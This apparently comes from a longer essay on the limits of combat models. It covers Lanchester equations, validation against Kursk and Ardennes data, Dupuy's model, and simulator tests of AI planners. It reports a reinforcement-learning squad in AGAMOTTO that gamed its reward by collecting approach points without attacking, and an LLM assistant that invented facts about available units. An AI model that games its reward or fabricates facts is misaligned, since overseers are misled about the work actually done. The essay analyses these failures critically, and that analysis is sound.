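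An error of 10% would be small for a single number that has to combine weapons, training, morale and position. Overestimates may also be more likely than underestimates. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes's observation that forces consistently overestimate their weapons before using them in war.

The same error hardly matters in a lopsided fight. With 2,000 Blue soldiers against 1,200 Red, Blue has about 1,744 survivors if the ratio is 1.5 and 1,713 if it is 1.35. But commanders seldom need a tool to predict who will win such a fight. A side that expects to lose badly will also avoid battle if it can, so the fights that take place may be more evenly matched than a random sample of possible fights.

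The equations leave out luck. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) revisits a version with random fluctuations that mathematicians can still solve exactly. If each casualty is a matter of chance, with odds that depend on how much fire each side can still deliver, a normal approximation gives these chances of a Blue victory:

| Blue against Red | Blue 1.5 times as effective | Blue 1.35 times as effective |
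|---|---|---|
| 100 against 120 | 60% | 34% |
| 1,000 against 1,200 | 80% | 10% |
| 10,000 against 12,000 | over 99% | under 1% |
| 2,000 against 1,200 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Luck matters a great deal in the smallest fight and averages out in the largest. A wrong estimate of effectiveness matters more as the fight gets larger. With 10,000 against 12,000, a tool set to an effectiveness of 1.5 would show near-certain victory for Blue in a battle Blue was almost certain to lose.

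Luck averages out like this only if it affects each soldier independently. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, assume instead that the fog of war is worse in large engagements, so they make the random disturbances grow with the size of both forces. In their equations, a battle ten times as large is just as uncertain as the smaller one. Their assumption is plausible for some kinds of bad luck, because weather or a misunderstood order can affect a whole force at once, but they derive it from theory and do not measure it.

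The tipping point does not depend on the square. Any model in which more strength eventually turns defeat into victory has a boundary between the two, and close to it a small error in the inputs can reverse the answer. A more detailed simulation has a more complicated boundary and more inputs to get wrong. The US Defense Department relies on simulations whose loss rates change with terrain, preparation and tactics, and Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, call the simple equations largely irrelevant to its modelling. They are right that critics should examine the simulations. MacKay values the square law for the thinking it provokes, but considers models of this family, fitted to past battles, of little use for predicting a particular one.

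### Reinforcements that make things worse

Many analysts accept that their models can't predict a battle but still trust them to show which of two options is better. The abstract of the 1997 journal version of *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* states that this requires a monotonic model, meaning one in which extra strength for one side never gives that side a worse result. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) showed in the original report, written for the research organisation RAND, that a very simple combat model can break this rule in a wide range of cases.

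*Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, a master's thesis (Vinyard, 2001), lists the rules of a combat model with no randomness. The model uses Lanchester's square law, with Blue soldiers four times as effective as Red ones, and adds decisions about when to reinforce or withdraw. Red calls for reinforcements when it has no more than 2.5 soldiers for every Blue one, or when it falls below 80% of its starting strength. Reinforcements come in blocks of 300 and take 70 time steps to arrive. Red withdraws, and loses, when it has no more than 1.5 soldiers for every Blue one or falls below 70% of its starting strength. Blue follows similar rules with different ratios.

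If Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red loses with small forces and, as expected, wins consistently once it starts with about 2,800 or more. If Blue starts with 450, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's starting force rises from 700 to 1,800. The thresholds can cause these reversals by changing when reinforcements arrive. With 1,120 soldiers against 450, Red has a ratio of 2.49 and calls for reinforcements at once. With 1,130, the ratio is 2.51, so Red waits until later losses trigger a call, and the 300 reinforcements arrive later.

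Dewar and colleagues linked the reversals to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point of a system with fixed rules soon grow large. They warned that larger models could behave the same way. Vinyard quotes their advice that analysts who use a model for comparisons either remove its simulated decisions or check that it is monotonic in the region of interest.

The report started an argument that lasted for years, much of it in *Phalanx*, a bulletin for military analysts. According to Vinyard, a reader named Louer replied that he had seen the problem in an Army model in 1971 and had fixed it by varying the inputs and making the decision thresholds random. Two of the RAND researchers and a colleague produced a counterexample in which random thresholds made the problem worse. Another analyst, Cooper, then found that other rules in the counterexample had kept those thresholds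 from taking effect. He also showed that the reversals disappeared from the part of the original model he examined if a side counted its reserves before deciding to withdraw.

Cooper's repair suggests that much of the chaos arose because simulated commanders gave up when help was on the way, which few real commanders would knowingly do. A chaotic model is therefore weak evidence that real battles are chaotic, and Dewar and his colleagues did not claim that they are. But a chaotic model is harmful in a planning tool even if real battles are orderly, because the tool's ranking of plans may depend on which side of a threshold a plan happened to fall on.

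Adding randomness usually helps, but Lucas (1997) found in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that where and how much randomness is added can change the results substantially. Vinyard, whose thesis Lucas supervised, varied the RAND model's 18 parameters in pairs and found reversals in 78 of the 144 sets of results. When he made the rates of loss random and averaged 1,000 runs for each starting position, his measure of the reversals fell by a factor of about 10,000 on average. Some other combinations of random parameters increased it a hundredfold.

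A tool that runs each plan only once lacks this protection. The Swedish battalion system is one such tool. The odd dip in its loss tables is a small reversal, and nobody has reported whether its results show others.

### An enemy who reacts

Unlike the weather, an enemy may change its behavior in response to how a forecast is used. Suppose Red has attacked in the north in 70% of past cases and in the south in the rest. Blue can guard only one side, and it holds 90% of the time if it guards the side Red attacks and 40% if it guards the other. Guarding the north gives Blue a 75% chance of holding, so a tool trained on the past attacks would recommend it. That forecast is well calibrated at first, but once Red notices that Blue always guards the north, it attacks in the south, and Blue's chance falls to 40%.

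Blue can protect itself by choosing with a coin toss. It then guesses right half the time and holds 65% of the time, whatever Red does. Red can also toss a coin to keep Blue from doing better than 65%. Theory can therefore give the result that good play guarantees even when nobody can predict the enemy's move, provided the 90% and 40% figures are right. A tool that always ranks the same plan first for the same inputs removes this protection, because an enemy with a copy of the software could work out what Blue will do.

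How far the argument applies depends on what the enemy knows and what it can still change. A column on the only road through a marsh can't react to a forecast of where it will be in ten minutes, but over a week it can turn back, wait or build a bridge. Gallitelli notes that predictions based on doctrine and recent operations rely on past experience and can't show when an opponent will act unconventionally. His examples are Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in 2022.

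An enemy can also corrupt the inputs. Suppose sensors report tanks in the north 90% of the time when the tanks are there and 10% of the time when they are in the south. If both places were equally likely beforehand, a report makes the north 90% likely. But if the enemy places convincing decoys in the north whenever its tanks go south, the report appears equally often in both cases and the probability stays at 50%. A tool that still displays 90% is calculating correctly from an error rate that no longer applies. A tool that accounted for the decoys would display 50%, which is correct but doesn't help locate the tanks. Some false data come from a force's own side. In Vietnam, as Gallitelli recounts, American units exaggerated their counts of enemy dead to please superiors who used the counts to measure progress.

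Hiding part of a force is often enough to change the predicted winner. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, reviews a version of the equations in which Blue sees only part of Red's force while Red sees all of Blue's. In the example of 1,000 against 1,200, Blue needs an effectiveness of about 1.55 if it sees 80% of Red's force and about 1.77 if it sees half. The estimate of 1.5, which had predicted a narrow Blue victory, is too low in both cases.

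A good tool would become less confident as its information got worse. Language models seem to do this badly. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of 136 tactical scenarios, tested several models with missing and contradictory intelligence. The quality of their decisions held up at first and then collapsed, and the models fell back on the simplest available measures instead of becoming more cautious.

### Friction

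Clausewitz distinguished what a commander doesn't know from the mishaps that make even the simplest task difficult, which he called friction. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a study of language models forecasting a current conflict, quotes his estimate that uncertainty obscures three quarters of the factors on which action in war is based. Friction includes a truck breaking down, a guide taking the wrong turning or a tired officer misreading a time, and no planning tool can list these events in advance.

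Friction in war mostly causes delay and waste rather than outright failure, because people repair the truck, ask the way and start early. If any failure ruined the plan, a plan of 200 small tasks, each with a 99.5% chance of success, would work only 37% of the time. Planners can estimate delay and waste even if they can't foresee the causes. Suppose a move consists of 25 tasks in a row, each taking 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5. If the delays are independent, the whole move takes 250 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 25, so it is proportionally much easier to predict than a single task. If mud slows all 25 tasks alike, the standard deviation can reach 125 minutes. Planners can get the averages from exercises, though exercises may not reproduce fear, exhaustion or enemy fire.

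Gallitelli goes further and argues, quoting a 1988 US congressional publication, that no mathematical model can include everything that decides a battle, since leadership, morale and tactical skill can't be quantified. As with the coin tosses in the first section, that rules out certainty but not useful probabilities, because a forecaster can still learn how widely results usually vary. Gallitelli also quotes Clausewitz, who thought the details of battles unpredictable but still made a statistical claim about them, that superior numbers are the most common element in victory.

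### What remains predictable

In the square-law example, the commander could instead ask for a range of outcomes. If Blue's effectiveness lies between 1.35 and 1.65, the model gives anything from 300 Red survivors to about 357 Blue survivors. Either side could win, so the range doesn't predict the victor, but it does give the commander a good reason not to attack yet.

A model that can't predict the result may still rank the options. Suppose Blue could wait for 200 more soldiers while Red's strength stayed the same. With 1,200 on each side, Blue would win with about 693 survivors at an effectiveness of 1.5, 611 at 1.35 and 490 at 1.2. Waiting beats attacking at all three values, because an error in the estimate affects both plans in the same direction. The ranking would be less reliable if the plans depended on different uncertain quantities, for example if one relied on artillery and the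 other on surprise, or if Red also used the time to bring up troops. Given the RAND result, a model with simulated decisions may fail even to rank the options correctly, so an analyst should check that small changes to the inputs don't change the order.

Planners can also choose the plan with the best worst-case result. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) applies this idea to a version of Lanchester's model that includes randomness, treats the model itself as uncertain, and assumes that Red uses all its available power. Planners can use this method without forecasting what Red will probably do. However, the chosen plan may do much worse than other plans against an enemy who is weaker or less clever than the worst case, and, like data farming, the method covers only what the planners thought to include.

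These arguments mostly don't apply to physical quantities such as fuel and flight times, as long as the enemy doesn't interfere. Totals over many fights may be predictable too. Davis and colleagues compare combat with a gas, whose pressure follows a simple law although nobody can track the molecules. Similarly, ambushes, withdrawals and exchanges of fire across a whole theatre may average out to a steady rate of loss. They call this a reasonable hypothesis and say that nobody knows when it holds. They say it clearly fails when one side can consistently exploit a longer range, because the separate fights then all favour that side instead of averaging out.

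## Combat models tested against recorded battles

Analysts can only find out how well a model describes combat by testing it against real battles. They enter what the archives record about the two forces, such as their numbers, weapons and positions. The model then calculates the winner, the losses or the distance gained, and the analysts compare the result with what happened. Few battles have good enough records on both sides, so much of the published work relies on two databases of daily strengths and losses from the Second World War, one for the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and January 1945 and one for Kursk in July 1943.

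### Fitting and forecasting

Many historical tests of combat models use information that no forecaster could have had before the battle. Analysts fit a model by adjusting its coefficients until the calculated losses match the recorded ones as closely as possible, so the calculation already includes the battle's outcome. A close fit shows that the equations can describe that battle. To test whether they can predict a battle, analysts have to set the coefficients on one and apply them unchanged to another. Even this is easier than forecasting in wartime, because analysts can find the enemy's true strength in the archives, while a staff at war has only an estimate.

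Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, measures fit with R², which compares the model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average daily loss every day:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect fit scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

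The score also depends on which quantity the analyst compares. Suppose a force of 50,000 loses 500 and 1,500 soldiers on alternate days for 20 days. A model that predicts 1,000 every day has an R² of 0 for daily losses. But its prediction of how many soldiers remain is never off by more than 500 and has an R² above 0.99. A developer who published only the second score would make the model look almost perfect.

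### Lanchester's equations in the Ardennes and at Kursk

Researchers usually test a general form of Lanchester's equations. If B and R are the strengths of the two sides, Blue loses a × R^p × B^q per day and Red loses b × B^p × R^q. The exponents p and q decide whose strength matters. Three pairs of values have names, and they have very different consequences for a commander who doubles Blue's force:

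| Law | p | q | Red's daily losses | Blue's daily losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | Double | Stay the same |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | Double | Double |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | Stay the same | Double |

Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, found that Lanchester's linear law fitted. To express each side's strength as one number, he counted a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40, and he weighted losses in the same way. He used ten of the 33 days and searched a grid of coefficients and exponents for the smallest squared error. Two of his four models included a factor for which side was attacking, but he left it out of the other two because it "is not generally known prior to warfare".

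In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, Fricker (1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and estimated the parameters by linear regression. He concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the data. His best model was closer to the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own size.

*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explains that studies of the same campaign had disagreed because many different combinations of exponents fit the data about equally well. It also found that none of the three named Lanchester laws fits particularly well. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) gives the R² values from that work as about 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, with little difference between the laws.

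With the right coefficients, all three laws reproduce the recorded losses about equally well, so Lucas and Turkes conclude that it doesn't matter which one an analyst uses. The choice does matter to a commander deciding whether to send reinforcements, because each law implies a different answer, and the data from these battles can't show which is right.

The Kursk records also show why the fits are poor. On 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, the weighted strength of all German combat units was 1% lower than the day before, and that of all Soviet units 5% lower. Yet weighted Soviet losses rose from 10,754 to 28,492. An equation that calculates losses only from the two sides' strengths can't produce such a jump unless its exponents are unrealistic.

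Some of the fitted exponents are absurd. One regression on the Kursk data, with an R² of only 0.11, gave a p of about 5.7, which implies that doubling the enemy's strength would multiply a side's losses by more than 50. When Dinges also let a program choose the weights for all combat units, the program set an artillery piece equal to 615 soldiers and a tank equal to one soldier. This raised the R² to 0.32, but few people who know the history of Kursk would accept those weights.

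Dinges obtained a much better fit by counting only the units that fought each day. The linear law then had an R² of 0.55 with Bracken's weights and 0.62 with every weight set to 1. He considers this one of the few cases in which a basic Lanchester law fits a real battle. The Soviets had more than twice as many tanks at Kursk overall, but the Germans had more in the units that were fighting.

This finding is useful to historians, but it helps forecasters less than one would expect from the R², because they cannot know for certain in the morning which enemy units will fight that day. Even with that knowledge, the linear law greatly underestimates the most important change. With Bracken's weights, it gives Soviet losses of about 14,900 on 11 July and 19,200 on 12 July, a rise of 29%. The recorded losses for the fighting units nearly tripled, from 9,104 to 26,292.

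Dividing the battle into phases improves the fit again. According to Pincombe and colleagues, Lucas and Dinges later split Kursk into four phases: the German attack on prepared defences, the attack on hasty defences, the defence against the counterattack, and the withdrawal. The R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. But using the average loss in each phase also gave 0.8, so the equations added nothing once the type of fighting was known. This suggests that a planner could look up typical historical losses for each type of operation instead of using the equations. But those averages would have to come from other battles, and here they came from Kursk itself.

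The closest test to a forecast is to apply the parameters estimated from one battle to the other. According to Dinges, Turkes tried this in an earlier thesis and found that the parameters Bracken and Fricker had estimated for the Ardennes did not fit Kursk. By a simple calculation, Bracken's linear model with the Ardennes parameters gives at most about 2,700 weighted losses for either side on 5 July 1943, the first day of heavy fighting at Kursk. The database records about 11,200 for each side, more than four times as many.

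Historical records can also mislead about cause and effect. Pincombe and colleagues found that each side's losses at Kursk followed its own numbers more closely than the enemy's. Taken literally, this would mean that reinforcements do nothing except add casualties. The analyst Speight had suggested that such results arise because commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting. Pincombe and colleagues doubt this explanation because it requires Lanchester's laws to hold, and their analysis found no support for them. But reinforcing threatened sectors would make strength and losses rise together even if none of those laws were true. A machine-learning program trained on these records could easily treat the reinforcements as the cause of the losses.

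The weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, predicted Soviet losses better than the number of soldiers did, with a correlation of 0.89. For most of the battle, ammunition use was unrelated to how many German soldiers were present, which makes sense because a battalion waiting in reserve fires very little. But a planner trying to predict losses can't know tomorrow's ammunition use.

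### Dupuy's model and 76 engagements

Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and military historian, developed the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM), which multiplies each side's strength by factors for the circumstances of the battle. He gave complete surprise a factor of about 2.2 and minor surprise 1.1. Dupuy set these values by judgement and, according to the Dupuy Institute, never checked them against his data himself. The model gives a single result for each battle, without a probability.

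In 1997 the Dupuy Institute published a test of its own model on 76 battalion-level engagements from the First World War to the late twentieth century. Its analysts first ran every battle as if both sides fought equally well, and the model predicted the correct winner or draw in 68% of cases. They then used the outcome of each battle to calculate a combat effectiveness value, a multiplier for how well one side had fought compared with the other, and ran the battle again, which raised the share to 84%. The 84% measures how well the model fit known results, because the multipliers were calculated from the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

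The 68% is closer to a forecast, but it needs a baseline. The larger side won 51 of the 76 battles, or 67%, so someone who knew only which side was larger would have done almost as well as the model. The Institute gives this comparison itself and describes the failed cases individually, which makes it possible to count the first-run results by period:

| Period | Battles | Larger side won | Model correct on first run |
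|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 17 (74%) | 13 (57%) |
| Second World War | 23 | 20 (87%) | 17 (74%) |
| After 1945 | 30 | 14 (47%) | 22 (73%) |
| All | 76 | 51 (67%) | 52 (68%) |

The simple rule was more accurate than the model for battles in both world wars. The model was more accurate only for battles after 1945, when the larger side lost more often than it won. The Institute suspects that its choice of battles explains why the model did better on modern battles than on Second World War battles, and that choice probably affected the simple rule's results too. The samples are small, but they give no reason to think that a detailed model is always more accurate than a simple rule.

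The Institute itself draws a more favourable conclusion, that users can rely on the model to predict the winner in about 70% of First World War battles, 80% of Second World War battles and over 90% of modern ones. For these figures, it did not count a wrong prediction against the model if the winner was hard to define, or if any expert would have expected the side that needed a higher effectiveness value to fight better.

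This is a fair allowance if a planner could have set the value beforehand, which seems likely for some battles. The model failed to predict four British victories in the Falklands in 1982 until the analysts gave the British a value of 2.4 at Goose Green, 1.7 at Two Sisters, 2.3 at Mount Longdon and 1.9 at Tumbledown. Goose Green was fought first, so a staff that had calculated 2.4 from that battle and kept it would presumably have predicted the other three victories.

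The allowance is harder to defend where the value seems only to compensate for the model's errors. To reproduce the American victory at Chaudun in 1918, the analysts needed a value of 2.5 for the US side, which they called outrageously high. In several battles, the correction made a correct prediction wrong. The defenders had suffered unusually few casualties, so the calculation rated them as better fighters and predicted a better result than they had achieved.

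A model can also predict the right winner but be far off on losses, which matter just as much to a commander. For the First World War, the analysts multiplied all losses by four before they began because they already knew the model's figures would not fit. At Tu-Vu, in French Indochina, the model predicted 140 losses among the Moroccan defenders and 208 among the attacking Viet Minh. The defenders actually lost 250 of 420 men, and the attackers 1,200 of 7,000. The Institute says this is because the model can't represent a force that attacks or defends regardless of losses. In the Falklands, by contrast, the casualty predictions were quite good for Goose Green and only a little low for the three later battles, though the model's attackers advanced too slowly in all four.

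Short fights are another weakness, which matters for tools that update during a battle. The Dupuy Institute found that a 12-hour run gave exactly half the casualties and half the advance of a 24-hour run, but real fighting is often concentrated in a few hours. The Institute therefore suggested that losses might increase with the square root of time, so that a six-hour battle would cause half the losses of a full day instead of a quarter. Until someone tests such a correction, a forecast for the next hour has less evidence behind it than one for the next day.

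### Forecasts made before the fighting

Analysts who test models on old battles know how those battles ended, even if they try not to use that knowledge. Forecasts published before a war avoid this problem. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* recounts that before the 1991 ground war against Iraq, the US Third Army expected a six-month war, with up to 20,000 Americans killed or wounded in the first five days. The ground campaign lasted about 100 hours. In the whole war, fewer than 200 Americans died in action and fewer than 500 were wounded, so the casualty forecast was more than 30 times too high.

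That comparison is a little unfair to the Third Army, because "up to 20,000" is an upper limit, and a staff that has to provide hospital beds has good reason to plan for a bad case. The forecast also gave no probability, so nobody can score it.

Outside the armed forces, some forecasters used models and others used judgement. The Dupuy Institute lists a December 1990 estimate by Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, who used a mathematical model of combat. It also lists a 15 January 1991 article in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that the United States could win decisively. Mearsheimer was right about the victory. The day the fighting ended, Mike Royko's column in the *Chicago Tribune* was headlined "Most Experts Really Blew It This Time". One war can't show which method is better, because with so many forecasts some were bound to come close.

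Forecasters had overestimated how well Iraqi forces would fight, but in early 2022 they underestimated Ukrainian forces. Many Western officials and analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days of a Russian invasion. Ukrainian forces held the city, and the Russian troops around it withdrew about five weeks after the invasion began. The public predictions were mostly expert judgement, so they provide little evidence about models. They do suggest that experts have trouble estimating how well a force will fight, which Dupuy's model did not account for on its first run.

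### The "base of sand"

In 1991, Davis and Blumenthal complained to the US Defense Department in *The Base of Sand Problem* that its combat models lacked a sound empirical basis. They did not oppose modelling. Like *Combat Modeling Issues*, their paper was concerned with the department's large simulations rather than Lanchester's simple equations. The poor fit of those equations to the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes therefore neither confirms nor answers the complaint. To answer it, the department would have to test the simulations against real battles.

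Analysts have rarely used the databases of the Ardennes and Kursk campaigns to validate combat models. The US Army's analysis agency used the Ardennes data to validate its Concepts Evaluation Model, a simulation of whole campaigns. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) calls this one of the few real validations outside the Institute's own work, and adds that the agency no longer uses the model. The Kursk database was popular with master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School, who used it to test Lanchester's equations, but according to the Institute nobody has used it to validate a working simulation.

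The Dupuy Institute builds such databases and has its own model to promote, so it has an interest in finding that others have neglected history. Some military analysts disagree with its account. In December 2018, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer published an article in *Phalanx*, partly to rebut one of the Institute's posts on the subject. An agency may also have done classified work. Still, a developer who wants commanders to trust a simulation could resolve this dispute for that simulation by publishing its results on battles it had not used before.

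### Machine learning and the choice of test battles

Machine learning can use historical records without the developer first choosing an equation. The developer trains a program on some battles and tests it on others, and the result depends heavily on which battles are kept for testing. If the developer chooses them at random, Mount Longdon may be in the training set and Tumbledown, which the same two armies fought a few days later, in the test set. The program can then score well by learning that the British won in the Falklands. To test whether it could forecast a new war, the developer has to keep all the battles of a war, or of a whole period, out of the training set.

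The Dupuy Institute's 76 battles show how much the choice of test battles can matter. Suppose a program learned from the 46 battles of the two world wars that the larger side wins 80% of the time, and then gave the larger side an 80% chance in each of the 30 later battles. It would predict the winner in only 14 of them, and its Brier score would be 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. If the developer instead drew the test set at random from all 76 battles, the program would learn a rate of about 67%, predict the winner about two times in three, and have a Brier score of about 0.22, which would make the same simple rule look useful. A commander who uses a planning tool at the start of a new war is in the first situation.

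## Tests inside simulators

Records of real battles are scarce, but a simulator can produce and fully record thousands of battles overnight. A simulator test can show whether a tool finds good plans for the simulated world, how long it takes, and whether it outperforms another method under the same rules, but not whether the simulated world resembles the battlefield. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap, and running more simulated battles doesn't narrow it.

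The gap also makes the top plan look better than it is. Suppose 100 plans would each succeed 60% of the time in reality, and the simulator's error varies from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan with the best simulated result will have a simulated success rate of about 85% on average, although it is no better than the other 99.

Failures in simulators are easier to interpret than successes. A tool that can't beat a simple simulated enemy on a map it has trained on for hours is unlikely to beat a real one. A US Army project has published an unusually detailed account of such a failure.

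### A squad attack in a copy of a training village

Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute designed *AGAMOTTO* for squad and platoon leaders, who may have only a few hours and no staff to help them plan. The leader draws a plan in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map app that US forces already use. The software sends the positions and routes to the RIDE simulator in a standard military message format. In the test, two squads of about ten soldiers with small arms fought each other in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the National Training Center in California.

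Playing back a leader's plan worked, in that the simulated squad followed the route it had received. Corbett then had the software look for its own way to destroy the enemy squad, using reinforcement learning. He allowed six hours, roughly the time such a unit has for planning, and one desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 with a single graphics card. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. The program knew only the coordinates of its own squad and of the objective, and it earned or lost points as follows:

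| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Destroying the enemy squad (ends the attempt) | +5 |
| Losing the whole friendly squad (ends the attempt) | −5 |
| Killing one enemy soldier | +0.45 |
| Losing one friendly soldier | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Reaching the limit of 5,000 steps | 0 |

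Training took 3.8 hours. The rewards stopped improving at an average of 7.75 points per attempt, but the squad had killed nobody. Corbett tried four more variants, changing one setting each time. One of them removed the "curiosity" bonus, a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

| Variant | Average reward | Training time (hours) | Enemy killed per attempt | Friendly losses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
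| Baseline | 7.75 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual soldiers | 2.04 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All five variants finished within the time limit, but only the last one killed any enemies, and it ranked fourth by reward. Its kills and losses probably count individual soldiers rather than whole squads, because an attempt ends when either squad is destroyed and the two averages add up to more than one. If so, the squad killed about a tenth of the enemies per attempt and lost an average of one soldier every two attempts. With only one result per variant, chance may explain part of the difference between them.

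### How the reward rose while the attack failed

Corbett thinks the program very likely settled too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring may also have contributed. An attempt without kills or losses can earn points only for moving closer to the enemy, so a reward of 7.75 requires at least 3,875 such decisions. A squad that moved closer at all 5,000 steps would earn 10 points, twice the bonus for destroying the enemy.

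Fighting is risky. Suppose the squad spends 1,000 decisions approaching, which earns 2 points, and then attacks. If it destroys all ten enemies and loses five of its own soldiers, it finishes with 2 + 5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 9 points. If it kills five enemies and loses everyone, it gets 2 + 2.25 − 5 − 5 = −5.75. To average more than the 7.75 points it can earn without fighting, it would have to win about 92% of its attacks. The learning method also discounts future rewards by 1% per decision, so points for a victory 500 decisions away count for less than 1% of their full value.

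Retreating and then advancing can even raise the program's score, because it gains more points for a decision that brings the squad closer than it loses for one that takes the squad away. One step back and one step forward add a net 0.0012 points, however short the steps. The published results don't show whether the squad moved back and forth like this or simply took a long route. Adding points for each metre gained and subtracting the same number for each metre lost would remove the benefit of going back and forth.

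Corbett's table is more useful than a reward curve alone because it also lists kills and losses, which show that the mission failed. A developer who published only the curve could have presented the variant with the shorter time horizon as the best of the five.

Even a successful attack in this simulator would have left a leader with serious doubts. The simulated soldiers can't enter buildings or take cover in them, which matters a lot in a village. They can't send two people ahead to check a road, use a drone or call for artillery, and they move in fixed formations instead of taking turns to advance and cover each other. Corbett still expects the playback of a leader's own plan to help with movement times, firing ranges and possible casualties. Movement times are the most reliable of these, since casualties depend heavily on cover.

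Corbett proposes starting the search from the leader's own plan instead of from random movements. One way to do this is generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second program learns to distinguish the leader's plan from the first program's, and the first is rewarded when the second classifies its plan as the leader's. This would teach the first program to copy the leader's plan but not to improve on it. Corbett prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic, which gives extra weight to the leader's better moves while still pursuing the points for the mission. He has not tested either method. Starting from a sensible plan should save time, but the second method would still use the table of points, so the program might learn to abandon the leader's attack and collect points for approaching.

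### COA-GPT and what followed it

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's 2024 planner, in a modified version of *StarCraft II*, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river and destroy 17 enemy units. They generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times. By COA-GPT's own score, the best version averaged 3.4% below a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. COA-GPT needed no simulated battles for training, whereas an earlier program that used reinforcement learning needed 112,000.

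The 50 runs provide less evidence for that comparison than their number suggests. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give nearly the same result, and the sample is closer to five plans than to 50 independent battles. The enemy was also easy to plan against. The program knew the enemy's positions. Enemy ground units moved to fixed positions at the river crossings and fired when someone came within range, while enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich list an enemy with its own intentions as future work.

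The human feedback also helped a great deal. To keep the test consistent, the researchers gave the same two instructions as feedback on every plan. The second was to send only the scout unit to one bridge and move the other ground forces in two groups towards the enemy artillery. That instruction is most of a plan, so part of the improvement came from the person who thought of it.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because it gave each unit one order at the start and never changed it, whereas the expert and the older programs could react throughout the battle. The score only partly reflects these losses, because trading units one for one does not lower it. *WARBENCH* warns that programs rewarded only for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

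Later systems added more checks. Huang and colleagues report that the Zhengzhou University planner, which tests its plans against simulated opponents, improved mission success by 19.4% and cut average costs by 41.7% compared with a language model that wrote its plan in one step. Both results come from the simulator, where success depended heavily on the opponent, so the improvement may not hold against a different one.

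Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, put a similar assistant in front of people while a simulation was running. The researchers, from the company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, chose OpenAI's models partly because of COA-GPT's results. Ten CAE employees without military experience protected a guarded site against intruders and other threats, with and without advice on what to do next. In the busier condition, with 14 threats in ten minutes, the results were:

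| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |

The research team found most of the advice credible but did not measure its accuracy. The advice didn't help users resolve more threats, and they investigated fewer, probably because they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text. The assistant also sometimes invented facts, such as telling one user that more armed units were available when there was only one. Trained soldiers with a better display might do better, and the task may have been too simple to need advice. But the experiment shows that, even in a simulator, the credibility of advice and its effect on results need to be measured separately.

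### Asking a language model the same question again

If a tool recommends an attack and then a withdrawal a minute later, with no new information, at least one recommendation is probably poor. Researchers can measure this inconsistency without knowing the right answer.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models in an invented crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each model had to advise the president in its own words, 20 times in each simulation. The researchers compared the answers using software that turns words into numbers representing their meaning in context and matches the most similar words in each pair of texts. They subtracted the similarity score from 1 and averaged the results over all 190 pairs, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones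 about 1. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so the researchers treated 0.25 or more as a real difference in content. All five models varied more than rewording could explain, and some pairs of recommendations had little or nothing in common.

A developer can reduce this variation by setting a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. But even at zero, most of the models' answers varied more when the prompt was reworded than they had when the same prompt was repeated at a higher temperature. Two staff officers who phrase the same question slightly differently could therefore get different advice without knowing it.

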